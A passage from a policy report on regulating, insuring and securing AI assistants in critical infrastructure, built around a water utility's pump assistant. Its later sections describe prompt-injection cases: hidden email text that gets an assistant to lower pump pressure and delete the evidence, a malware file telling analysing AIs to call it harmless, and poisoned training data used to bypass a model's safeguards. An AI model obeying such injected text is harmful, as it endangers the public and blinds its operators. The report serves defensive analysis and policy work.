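The first option needs a new law and a regulator inside the Department of Commerce. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and government teams would test the riskiest developers' security by attacking their systems. Fines would start at $100,000 for problems such as missing documents and at $10 million for critical violations, with further daily penalties until the company fixed them. The second option would extend FedRAMP to model developers. Under the third, companies would join a consortium voluntarily, but members would have to obey its rules or lose their certificate. Under the fourth, government would help with technical standards, share intelligence, test developers' defences and vet their staff, but there would be no common standards to enforce.

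These ratings are judgements that follow largely from how Mitch and colleagues define each option. The first option rates high for compliance because it would have strong legal powers and cover every high-risk developer. But HIPAA is also mandatory, and its auditors found widespread violations. The burden of industry-led certification is also less clear than the table suggests, because they call it moderate elsewhere in the study.

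The first option would work poorly for utilities. It sorts models into three tiers by the amount of computing used to train them, which roughly indicates what a model can do but doesn't reflect what an integrator connects it to. A small, old model that controls every pump in a city is more dangerous than the largest model used only to draft newsletters. Mitch and colleagues also suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. That would limit an integrator with $5 million in revenue to $100,000 in total fines, which is the smallest fine on their scale.

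### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a category that fits utilities better because it is based on a system's purpose. The act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This infrastructure category does not include hospitals or banks, but other parts of the act cover many medical devices, emergency triage and credit scoring.

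The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment moves the detailed requirements for machinery, which can include a powered pump, into the EU's machinery law, with the same deadline.

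#### Whether the pump assistant is high-risk

Under the amended act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools used only for assistance, efficiency or automation do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The weak pump assistant can change any pump, so it probably qualifies under the second test. The better one probably does not qualify, because it can only add to a list of proposals, which must pass a limit check and an engineer's review before they take effect.

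However, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the act's preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A program that ran a plant's pumps would fall outside this description, however dangerous its failure, because the plant needs it to function. Preambles guide the interpretation of EU laws but do not override them.

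The Commission has also published examples of high-risk and excluded systems through its AI Act Service Desk. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, and so is a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Tools that predict maintenance on gas pipelines or forecast electricity demand are not. In digital infrastructure, the Service Desk also excludes tools that manage trouble tickets or help staff use a technical guide, which are typical jobs for a language model. It excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because it finds no direct link between the system and potential harm, although it accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability.

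These examples come from guidelines that were still a draft in September 2026, and the European Commission says it may update them. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the draft lists six kinds of safety function and excludes systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise. Under that approach, an assistant that can affect the pumps only by advising an engineer falls outside the category. This gives integrators a useful reason to cut an assistant's permissions, but it also exempts a product that could mislead the engineer every day. The limit check, which protects people most in the better design, is not covered in its own right either, because it is ordinary software and not AI.

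#### The cybersecurity article

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life. The article covers data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models, inputs designed to make a model fail, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not use the term "prompt injection", but it requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or outputs, a description that fits prompt injection.

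No model could literally meet this duty or ETSI's similar provision. But the article requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so an integrator could argue that strict permissions and a limit check are enough. That reading would be sensible, but companies would need a standard or a ruling to rely on it. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in this article and in Article 55, which covers the security of the most capable general-purpose models. They add that earlier research had paid little attention to these provisions.

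Ludvigsen (2025) goes further in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, arguing that language models conflict with good security practice and EU security law because the technology has inherent weaknesses and it is hard to trace how the models reach an answer. The paper is mainly about companies that use models to build security systems, and some of its evidence on the models' coding ability comes from studies from 2022 and 2023, long before today's models. The remedies it proposes still apply to a pump assistant. They are surrounding the model with other systems, doing more than the law requires, and in some situations not using a language model at all.

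### The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2

An assistant that is not classified as high-risk still has to meet the EU's general rules for digital products. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act covers hardware and software on the EU market that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network. From 11 December 2027, when most of its obligations apply, manufacturers will have to design products securely and handle vulnerabilities during a support period. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions, regulators will also treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so the Cyber Resilience Act may become the main security test under both laws.

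One of its requirements is that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this relevant. This is awkward for language models because prompt injection is widely known. If regulators count it as a vulnerability of the model, the requirement could keep every product that uses a language model off the market. If they assess the product as a whole, the better pump assistant could pass and the weak one would fail.

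The duty to report took effect first, on 11 September 2026. Since then, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Under Article 14 of the act, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The national response team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries, but the European Commission notes that the team may delay this in exceptional cases for security reasons.

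The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty also covers products sold before the act's main rules apply, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. Manufacturers must report what they learn, but they don't have to search their old products for problems. So if an integrator learned today that an attacker had used a flaw in an assistant that a utility bought in 2024, the integrator would have to report it.

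As adopted in 2022, the NIS2 directive places duties on most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors that include energy, transport, banking, health and water. They must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and their managers must approve and oversee the measures. They must also give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. These duties apply to any technology, so a utility must include its AI assistant in its risk management, but the directive has no specific instructions on how to secure one.

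### Who has to do what

The three laws use different names for the companies involved. For an assistant that an integrator sells to a water utility, the duties would usually fall as follows:

| Law | Developer | Integrator | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the assistant is high-risk | Agrees in writing what information and access to give the integrator | Designs, tests and documents the system, and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, oversees the system and keeps its logs |
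| Cyber Resilience Act | Has duties for products it sells itself | Builds a secure product, repairs flaws and reports exploited ones | Has none as a customer |
| NIS2 | Has duties only if covered in another role, such as cloud provider | Mostly feels it through customers' contracts | Manages its risks and suppliers, and reports significant incidents |

The written agreement should help integrators meet their obligations for models they cannot inspect. The 2026 amendment requires the agreement to specify the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply, and makes a breach of this duty punishable by a fine.

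But the amendment leaves a gap when an operator changes a product's use. If a utility buys a general office assistant and connects it to the pumps, the utility may become the legal "provider" of a high-risk system and take on the duties in the integrator's column. The original maker would normally have to hand over documents, explain known failures and give access for testing, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many makers will presumably add this restriction to their terms.

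A model that runs on the developer's own servers creates another gap. The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing only if the product's manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for it. An integrator that rents a model from a large developer may therefore have to vouch for a product whose most important part the act does not cover.

The rules for existing products could matter most in the next few years. A company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. That deadline may cover a city water department's systems but probably not a private water company's. Integrators have a reason to release a product early and avoid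 significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

### Box-ticking, outdated rules and small operators

Critics of mandates often complain that companies learn to pass the audit instead of protecting themselves. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may complete the prescribed steps and assume that they are secure. This risk is real when a rule requires a document, such as a risk assessment that nobody reads again, but smaller when it requires a change to the product itself. A utility that removes its assistant's access to the pumps only to satisfy an auditor is as well protected as one that does so out of conviction. Similarly, the defence contractors who had no multi-factor authentication would have been more secure if they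 had added it just to pass an audit.

The complaint that rules age quickly is better supported, since the chemical-plant guidance went more than a decade without an update. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by putting lasting outcomes in the law and technical details in a standard that a named body must review every year or two. Clinton's proposal for the Internet Security Alliance would instead let rules expire once they stop passing a cost-benefit test. The chemical programme shows the risk of letting rules expire, because its enforceable requirements, including the useful ones, ended when its authority ran out. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force until a new one replaces it.

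Small operators have the strongest case against mandates. Mitch and colleagues report that security requirements have deterred some small firms from defence work altogether, because compliance takes constant upgrades, assessments and training. The trouble that small health care providers had with risk assessments suggests that specific rules would help small operators more than the flexible ones people often propose. A utility with one IT manager may find "this account must not have these permissions" much easier to follow than an instruction to analyse its own risks.

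NIS2 mostly exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, unless their country has identified them as critical. This spares small organisations the work of complying, but an attack on a small water utility can still harm its customers, and an intruder can use small organisations to reach larger partners.

A better way to help small operators is to put more of the duty on the integrator, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. Suppose 200 water utilities use the same assistant. If each paid $50,000 for a full audit, they would spend $10 million in total. If the integrator instead paid $200,000 for one thorough audit of the product, and each utility paid $5,000 to have its own permissions and connections checked, the total would be $1.2 million. The integrator would recover the cost of its audit by charging each utility $1,000 more. The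 local check would still be needed to catch a utility that had let the assistant use its shared maintenance account.

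## Liability, safe harbours and insurance

Liability law relies on the people an attack harms to sue whoever should have prevented it, whereas a binding rule needs inspectors to find violations before anything goes wrong. In the Gordon-Loeb example, an attack costs the utility $10 million and the public $90 million. If courts made the utility pay the public's whole loss, it would face the full $100 million and choose to spend $6.07 million on security, the best amount for society, without a regulator having to pick the safeguards. In practice victims recover much less, partly because the law requires them to prove a great deal.

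### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose an integrator could replace the pump assistant's shared maintenance account for $50,000, and this would lower the chance of a $100 million loss by one percentage point. The replacement would prevent $1 million in expected losses, so leaving the account in place is negligent under Hand's test.

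In theory, strict liability and negligence both lead the utility to the same budget of $6.07 million. Strict liability does this by making the utility count the public's losses as well as its own. Under negligence, if a court treats $6.07 million as reasonable care, a utility that spends that much owes the public nothing and has a total expected cost of $6.78 million, compared with at least $13 million if it spends less. At that budget, $6.36 million of expected public loss remains, which the utility bears under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence.

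Negligence also requires a court to decide what reasonable care means for a technology only a few years old. Strict liability avoids most of that question. It also gives the liable party a reason to be careful about decisions that courts rarely question, such as whether to connect a language model to pumps at all.

### Who would pay for a water outage

Suppose a forged email leads the weak pump assistant to cut the pressure, and a district has no safe water for two days. Some residents fall ill, restaurants close and a hospital has to move patients. The attacker is plainly to blame, but is probably anonymous or in another country.

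The residents would turn to the utility first, but many American cities have some immunity from negligence claims, and regulators often let private utilities limit their liability for interruptions. In 1928 New York's highest court rejected a claim against a water company whose hydrants had too little pressure to save a burning warehouse, partly because the company could otherwise have owed a duty to an indefinite number of people. The restaurants would do no better, since American courts generally refuse negligence claims for lost income without injury or property damage.

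The utility could then try to recover its own $10 million from the integrator. Software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost revenue, so if the assistant costs $60,000 a year, the utility might recover only $60,000. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in a French trade publication, reports that JPMorgan's terms already make the customer bear losses caused by its AI agent.

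Anyone who sues must also prove what caused the harm. The weak assistant logs in with the same account as the maintenance staff, so the records may not show whether the assistant or a person changed the pressure. The missing log therefore makes the maker harder to sue, even though it also makes the product more dangerous.

The developer is even harder to hold liable. It may have no contract with the utility and may be based abroad. It would also argue, with some justification, that its model was safe enough until the integrator gave it control of every pump.

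### The EU Product Liability Directive

EU law removes several of these obstacles, but only for some victims. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

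The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends product liability to software that customers use over the internet, and counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An integrator therefore can't avoid liability by renting out an AI assistant instead of selling it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A security weakness can count as a defect even if the manual warns about it. The manufacturer is no less liable if an attacker exploits the weakness. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but that would be hard to argue about prompt injection, which security agencies have described publicly.

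The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, with some help:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes a product without the logging that the law requires, so a missing log would count against the manufacturer.
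- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

A resident who fell ill could sue both the integrator and the developer, the latter as the maker of a defective component. If the developer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. But a component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the larger product. That defence would probably protect the developer of the weak pump assistant, because the danger there comes from the permissions. The integrator, who could have removed those permissions cheaply, would then bear the cost.

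The utility could also face claims as a manufacturer. The directive counts water and electricity as products, so contaminated water can be a defective product. A utility that connects an AI office assistant it bought to its pumps may also become the manufacturer of the modified product.

Neither a contract nor national law can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, so a member state could not offer a safe harbour against these claims. Meeting a security standard can help a manufacturer argue that its product was safe, but the court decides whether it was.

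The directive's main weakness for critical infrastructure is the short list of losses it covers. In the water outage, the results would be roughly these:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resident made ill by untreated water | Yes | Personal injury |
| Resident's boiler ruined by a pressure surge | Yes | Private property |
| Restaurant's lost takings | No | Financial loss without injury or damage |
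| Hospital's cost of moving patients | No | Only people can claim, not organisations |
| Utility's burnt-out pump | No | Equipment used only for work |

If an attack cuts off the water supply but hurts nobody, the public may recover almost none of its losses under the directive. National contract and negligence law still applies, but claimants face the obstacles described above.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. The national laws will also differ in their details. Finland, for example, will continue to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered.

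#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law to the AI Act that would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 the European Parliament split over reviving it. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the amendments to the AI Act, replied that the act already provides a full rulebook.

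Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. The AI Act lets authorities fine a company, but the fines do not go to the people the company harmed. The stronger objection to a new law is that the Product Liability Directive now covers injuries caused by software, and courts have not yet had a chance to apply it.

That directive leaves a gap for models still under development, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has not put on the market or into service. In the interview programme *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses who should be responsible for harm during testing, a question that became pressing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Stanciuc says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks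 on their own.

### American law in 2026

The United States has no general federal law that makes software companies pay for insecure products. Victims depend mostly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration proposed federal liability for software makers that neglect reasonable precautions and a safe harbour for those that develop software securely.

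Two Senate bills from 2025 would move AI liability law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by AI systems bring product liability claims in federal court. The RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits over tools that professionals use, if the developers publish technical information about their models.

State attorneys general have turned to existing laws. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that 15 of them wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face, asking the company to preserve its records and warning that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August and California followed on 30 September. These investigations could lead to penalties or court orders, which would give developers a reason to be careful even where private victims cannot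 sue. However, they are a poor substitute for compensation, and the laws were written to address deceived customers and leaked data, so they are poorly suited to harms such as a city losing its water supply.

### State safe harbours

Several states have reduced liability for companies that can show good security. Nevada's law took effect in 2010, and Ohio followed in 2018 with the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. In Ohio, a company qualifies if it keeps and follows a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or FedRAMP's. The programme must suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. If someone sues over a data breach and alleges poor security, the company can use its programme as a defence.

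The defence covers only tort claims (claims for wrongful harm outside a contract) over breaches of personal information. It would not help the water utility after an outage, or give the utility any reason to prevent one.

The states' laws differ in what they require and what they offer. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a law firm's survey, sorts them into three groups:

| Protection | States | What the company must do |
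|---|---|---|
| A defence in court | Ohio, Utah, Iowa, Oklahoma | Follow a written programme based on a recognised framework (Oklahoma: use "reasonable safeguards" and give notice of breaches) |
| No class actions | Tennessee, Nebraska | Avoid gross negligence and deliberate misconduct |
| Limited or no damages | Nevada, Connecticut, Texas | Follow a recognised framework (Nevada: the payment-card standard or encryption) |

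Tennessee and Nebraska shield companies from class actions over data breaches unless the company was grossly negligent, and neither state requires a security programme in return. Many victims lose too little to sue alone, so without a class action they may have no practical way to recover their losses.

Companies also have to keep up with changes to the frameworks. Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick?* notes that Ohio allows a year to adopt a new version and Connecticut six months. Utah is more lenient about compliance. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company there need only "reasonably" comply with its own programme, and can qualify with a reasonable programme of its own design.

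Lawyers doubted from the start that Ohio's defence would be worth much, and Mondaq's *Ohio Law Offers Safe Harbor to Companies Meeting Cyber Standards* compared the protection to "a really small umbrella in a downpour". Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* warned that the company has to prove it qualifies, which is hard when the frameworks are general and most have no formal certification. *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, added that a judge might have to go through hundreds of pages of technical documents to end a case early, so the company could still face an expensive lawsuit.

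Their doubts still look reasonable. Crowell & Moring's survey appeared more than seven years after Ohio's law took effect, and it cites no case that a company won with one of these defences. That is weak evidence that the laws have failed, because a good defence may lead claimants to settle cheaply or not to sue. But it does not support the idea that the laws have changed what companies spend.

### The SAFETY Act

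The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 avoids one of Ohio's problems because the government reviews the technology before an attack. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when companies feared that a failed security product could bankrupt them. A seller submits evidence to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that its anti-terrorism technology works. If DHS approves the technology, the seller's liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed an agreed amount of insurance, and victims cannot claim punitive damages. A higher level of approval, called certification, also creates a presumption that the seller is not liable for the design. Victims can overcome that presumption by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application to DHS.

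Companies have used the application process far more than the legal protection. DHS has approved hundreds of products and services, including stadium security plans and, in 2015, malware-detection products from the cybersecurity company FireEye. The best-known attempt to use the protection in court followed the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel, argued that the act barred victims' claims because its security contractor held a certification. MGM then settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

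The SAFETY Act applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was terrorism. Shutting off the water for a ransom might not qualify, and investigators may not know for months who was responsible. Clinton's proposal for the Internet Security Alliance avoids this restriction by borrowing only the act's general design. It would give a "SAFETY Act–style safe harbor" to AI developers and deployers that adopt recognised standards for security and red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Clinton calls liability protection "the strongest behavioral lever". Advance review would give companies the certainty that Ohio's law lacks, but an approval for the pump assistant should lapse when the integrator adds a tool or a connection.

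### Why the baseline decides the result

Whether a safe harbour improves security depends mostly on how demanding its baseline is. Suppose courts make the utility pay for 30% of the public's losses. An attack then costs it $10 million plus $27 million, and it spends:

z* = √(0.5 × 37) − 1 = $3.30 million

The utility's total expected cost, including losses and compensation, is $7.60 million. The state now offers a safe harbour, under which a utility that spends a set amount on security owes the public nothing. The utility will accept if this lowers its total cost. All figures except the probabilities are in millions of dollars.

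| Rule | Utility spends | Breach probability | Total cost to utility | Public's loss after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 1.24 | 22% | 3.47 | 20.12 |
| Courts recover 30% | 3.30 | 12% | 7.60 | 7.32 |
| Same, with safe harbour at $2 million | 2.00 | 17% | 3.67 | 15.00 |
| Same, with safe harbour at $6.07 million | 6.07 | 7% | 6.78 | 6.36 |

The $2 million safe harbour makes things worse, because the utility cuts its spending by $1.3 million and the public's loss doubles. The $6.07 million safe harbour raises the utility's spending to the social optimum. The utility accepts it because protection from liability is worth more to it than the extra spending. The public gives up all compensation but is still better off than under liability alone, because attacks succeed less often.

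Any baseline below $3.30 million would reduce security, and the utility would accept a baseline as high as about $7.0 million. Setting the baseline somewhat too high is much safer than setting it too low. A $7.0 million baseline would raise society's total expected cost only about $0.1 million above the minimum, while the $2 million baseline raises it by $5.5 million.

A demanding safe harbour attracts companies only if it removes a large liability. If the public recovered 10% of its losses in court, the utility would refuse any baseline costing more than about $4.2 million. It would accept the $6.07 million baseline only if the public recovered at least 22%. Recovery could easily fall below that where cities have immunity or most losses are purely financial. Lawmakers who want a safe harbour to work may have to strengthen liability first.

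The calculation assumes that the utility knows these figures, cares only about average outcomes and can pay what it owes. Above all, it assumes that the baseline measures real security. Suppose the utility spent half of the $6.07 million on documents that stopped no attacks. It would still accept, because its total cost would be $7.31 million. But the public would lose its right to compensation, and the chance of a breach would be slightly higher, at 12.4% compared with 11.6% under liability alone.

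Ohio's approach is vulnerable to this. A company could have a written programme that conforms to a respected framework and still run the weak pump assistant, because the frameworks mainly cover how an organisation manages security in general. A safe harbour for language models should depend on what an auditor can check in the product, such as the assistant's permissions and the limit check. It should also protect each company only for its own part. Otherwise, a utility that later gave the assistant a shared account could use the integrator's certificate as a defence.

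### How insurers could price secure design

A utility that cannot pay $27 million in compensation has little reason to fear a judgment for that amount, since it can lose no more than it has. Insurance can restore some of the incentive to prevent harm. If the law requires utilities to carry it, an insurer with enough money would pay the claim, and so has its own reason to check the utility's security.

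If the premium equalled the expected loss, insuring the utility's own $10 million loss would cost $2.24 million at about a 22% chance of a breach and $0.71 million at about 7%. An insurer could send someone to run the auditor's checks on the pump assistant and charge less for the better design. It could also refuse to cover any assistant with a shared maintenance account.

But the discount of $1.53 million is far smaller than the $4.83 million of extra spending needed to earn it, because premiums reflect only the losses that the policyholder would otherwise bear. If the utility also had to compensate the public for its full $90 million loss, the same improvement would lower the premium by about $15.3 million, which would more than cover the spending. Insurers can therefore reinforce good liability rules but cannot replace them.

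The premium must also depend on how secure the utility actually is. If every utility paid the same premium and the insurer covered every loss, a utility would save money by spending nothing on security. Insurers usually deal with this through questionnaires, inspections and deductibles (the part of each loss that the customer pays). An insurer would learn very little about the pump assistant by asking on a questionnaire whether a company "uses AI securely".

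Insurers also lack the loss data they need to price the risk of prompt injection in plants. The public warnings describe no confirmed attack there, and past losses from ordinary software may be a poor guide.

Insurers also lack independent risks. Suppose an insurer covers 100 utilities, each with a 5% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. It expects $50 million in claims. If the attacks are unrelated, the chance of more than 12 claims is only about 0.15%, so $120 million in premiums and reserves would nearly always be enough. If all 100 utilities use assistants built on the same model, and a flaw in it affects all of them, the insurer still expects $50 million in claims on average but has a 5% chance of owing $1 billion.

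Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related claims from their policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI, for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies from January 2026. Companies can also buy separate cyber cover. But an exclusion gives a utility no credit for a better design, because it removes cover whether the utility's assistant can control every pump or only fill in a form.

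Reed Smith advises companies affected by the Product Liability Directive to check how their product, cyber and professional policies divide responsibility and what they exclude. If a forged email led to contaminated water, the harm could be covered by none of the three, because a cyber policy may exclude bodily injury and a general liability policy may exclude cyberattacks or AI.

### Whether government should stand behind insurers

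A government backstop is a promise to pay part of insurers' losses after an extreme event. Clinton proposes one for AI and cyber risk, and compares it to the response to the Dust Bowl, the 1930s drought after which the federal government began to insure crops. A closer precedent is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers had withdrawn terrorism cover after the 11 September attacks, and Congress agreed to share their losses above a deductible in future attacks.

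Supporters argue that no private insurer can hold $1 billion in reserve for a flaw that may never appear. Without a government backstop, they say, insurers will exclude the largest losses or charge more than small utilities can afford. A government would probably pay for emergency help anyway after a widespread loss of water or power. If it agrees the terms beforehand, it can ask for premiums and better security in return, which it cannot do during a crisis.

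The main argument against a government backstop is that it makes the risk cheaper to take. Suppose the insurer of the 100 utilities pays the first $200 million of a shared failure and a fifth of the rest, and the government pays the remaining $640 million. If that failure has a 5% annual chance, the backstop costs taxpayers an expected $32 million a year, or $320,000 per utility. If the government doesn't charge for it, utilities that all depend on one model are subsidized for doing so. Utilities that use unrelated models would get almost none of this subsidy, because their combined losses would almost never be large enough to trigger the payment.

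A backstop would also give insurers less reason to inspect, since they would keep only part of the largest losses. Introducing one now might discourage them from developing cover for a market that is still young. Reserves and private reinsurance, in which insurers insure each other, may grow as insurers learn more about the losses.

The backstop would work better if the government charged for protection according to how many policyholders depend on the same model. In the example, a fee of $320,000 for each utility on the shared model would cover the expected cost and give the next utility a reason to choose a different one. The government could also limit the scheme to operators that pass the auditor's checks. It would still have to estimate the chance of a shared failure, without better loss data than insurers have. Until better data exist, a small, temporary scheme with a high deductible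 would be preferable to an open-ended guarantee because it would limit the cost of a wrong estimate.

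## What attack data is and how companies exchange it

Attack data are records of attempted and successful attacks on a model or a system built on it, including the weaknesses those attacks used. Insurers need these records to price the risk of prompt injection. Integrators could use them to decide what to repair, and other operators could use them to learn what to look for. Much of this information never leaves the company where the attack happened. According to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, has complained that organisations often investigate AI security incidents internally and do not share the lessons.

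### Kinds of attack data

One attack can leave several kinds of record. For the water utility's pump assistant, they might look like this:

| Kind | Example | Who can use it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | Hidden instructions in a forged email | Developer trains and tests its model on reworded versions |
| Log of the agent's actions | Assistant read the email, logged in and changed a pump | Operator learns which settings to check and restore |
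| Weakness used | The model that reads email can also change pumps | Integrator removes the permission |
| Defence that failed | A text filter passed the email | Integrator stops relying on it, and other buyers learn its limits |
| Test findings | Hired testers got 3 of 50 forged emails through | Integrator repairs the product before an attacker tries |
| Incident report | Pressure fell for 20 minutes until staff noticed | Other operators improve their monitoring and fallback plans |

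Test findings are usually the easiest to share, because testers can work without real customers' data. Incident reports have to come from operators, because only they know how an incident affected the service they run, such as a water supply.

Attack data also includes blocked attempts, such as the rejected forms in the better pump assistant's log. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that "the highest value will come from near misses", because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

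### Why a prompt is harder to share than an address

Security teams have long exchanged indicators, such as the internet address an attacker uses or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A firewall can block a listed address within seconds, even if nobody at the receiving company understands the attack, and the attacker then needs a new address.

An injected prompt is much easier to replace. In the AutoDojo tests, reworded attacks got past the PIGuard filter, and they would get past a shared list of forbidden sentences too. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, therefore proposes that analysts label what the attacker wants the system to do, whatever the wording. For example, "Show current customer info" and "pull the active account record" would get the same label.

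McHugh applies this scheme to a malware sample that Check Point Research found in June 2025. The file contained a message telling any AI that analysed it to report no malware. The trick failed on the models Check Point tested, but an analyst who files it under "make the defender's AI call this harmless" can connect it with a later, better version that uses different words. McHugh works for Preamble, an AI security company, and offers no test of the scheme. McHugh does cite earlier work in which a different set of labels raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from 65.9% to 78.0%.

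Attack data can also help developers whose products were not attacked. This is clearest for data poisoning, because several developers may train on the same public web pages. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator who placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. A traditional indicator, such as the address of a poisoned page, works well here because a developer that has it can delete its own copy of the page before training.

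Prompts carry over less reliably, as the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the AutoDojo tests showed. The same prompt can also work on one attempt and fail on the next. A useful record therefore has to include the model and version, and McHugh recommends adding a range of expected success rates instead of just noting that the attack worked, as older formats would.

The records also contain a lot of private information. A log from a hospital assistant may contain every patient note the assistant read before the attack. In a utility's log, the sensitive parts are more likely to be account names and the layout of the plant.

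Finally, the injected text can still be dangerous to whoever receives it. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes how an attacker could report a malicious address to a public threat feed and hide an injection in the description. A company's security assistant would then read the injection when it looks up the address. This is a threat model, not an observed attack, but it follows from the way language models read text. A company that receives attack data should give it to a quarantined model without tools, as the better pump assistant does with email.

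Some models' safeguards may also block them from analysing attack data. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that this happened when Hugging Face tried to analyse its own breach with leading closed models. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### A record from the water utility

Suppose the weak pump assistant receives an email about replacing a seal on pump 3. In white text on the white background, the sender has also written that the summary is finished and that the assistant should now lower the pump to 1 bar and then delete the email. The assistant does both. Twenty minutes later, an engineer sees a low reading on a separate pressure sensor and restores the setting before anyone loses water.

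The utility's log shows only the shared maintenance account, so the change looks like a colleague's mistake until someone recovers the deleted email from a backup. Poorly secured products thus tend to produce poor attack data, and some attacks on them will probably be recorded as human error.

The utility keeps the original email and the complete log, and prepares a shorter record for others. The first seven rows below restate McHugh's seven components of a prompt injection in plainer words. The last three add other information a defender would want.

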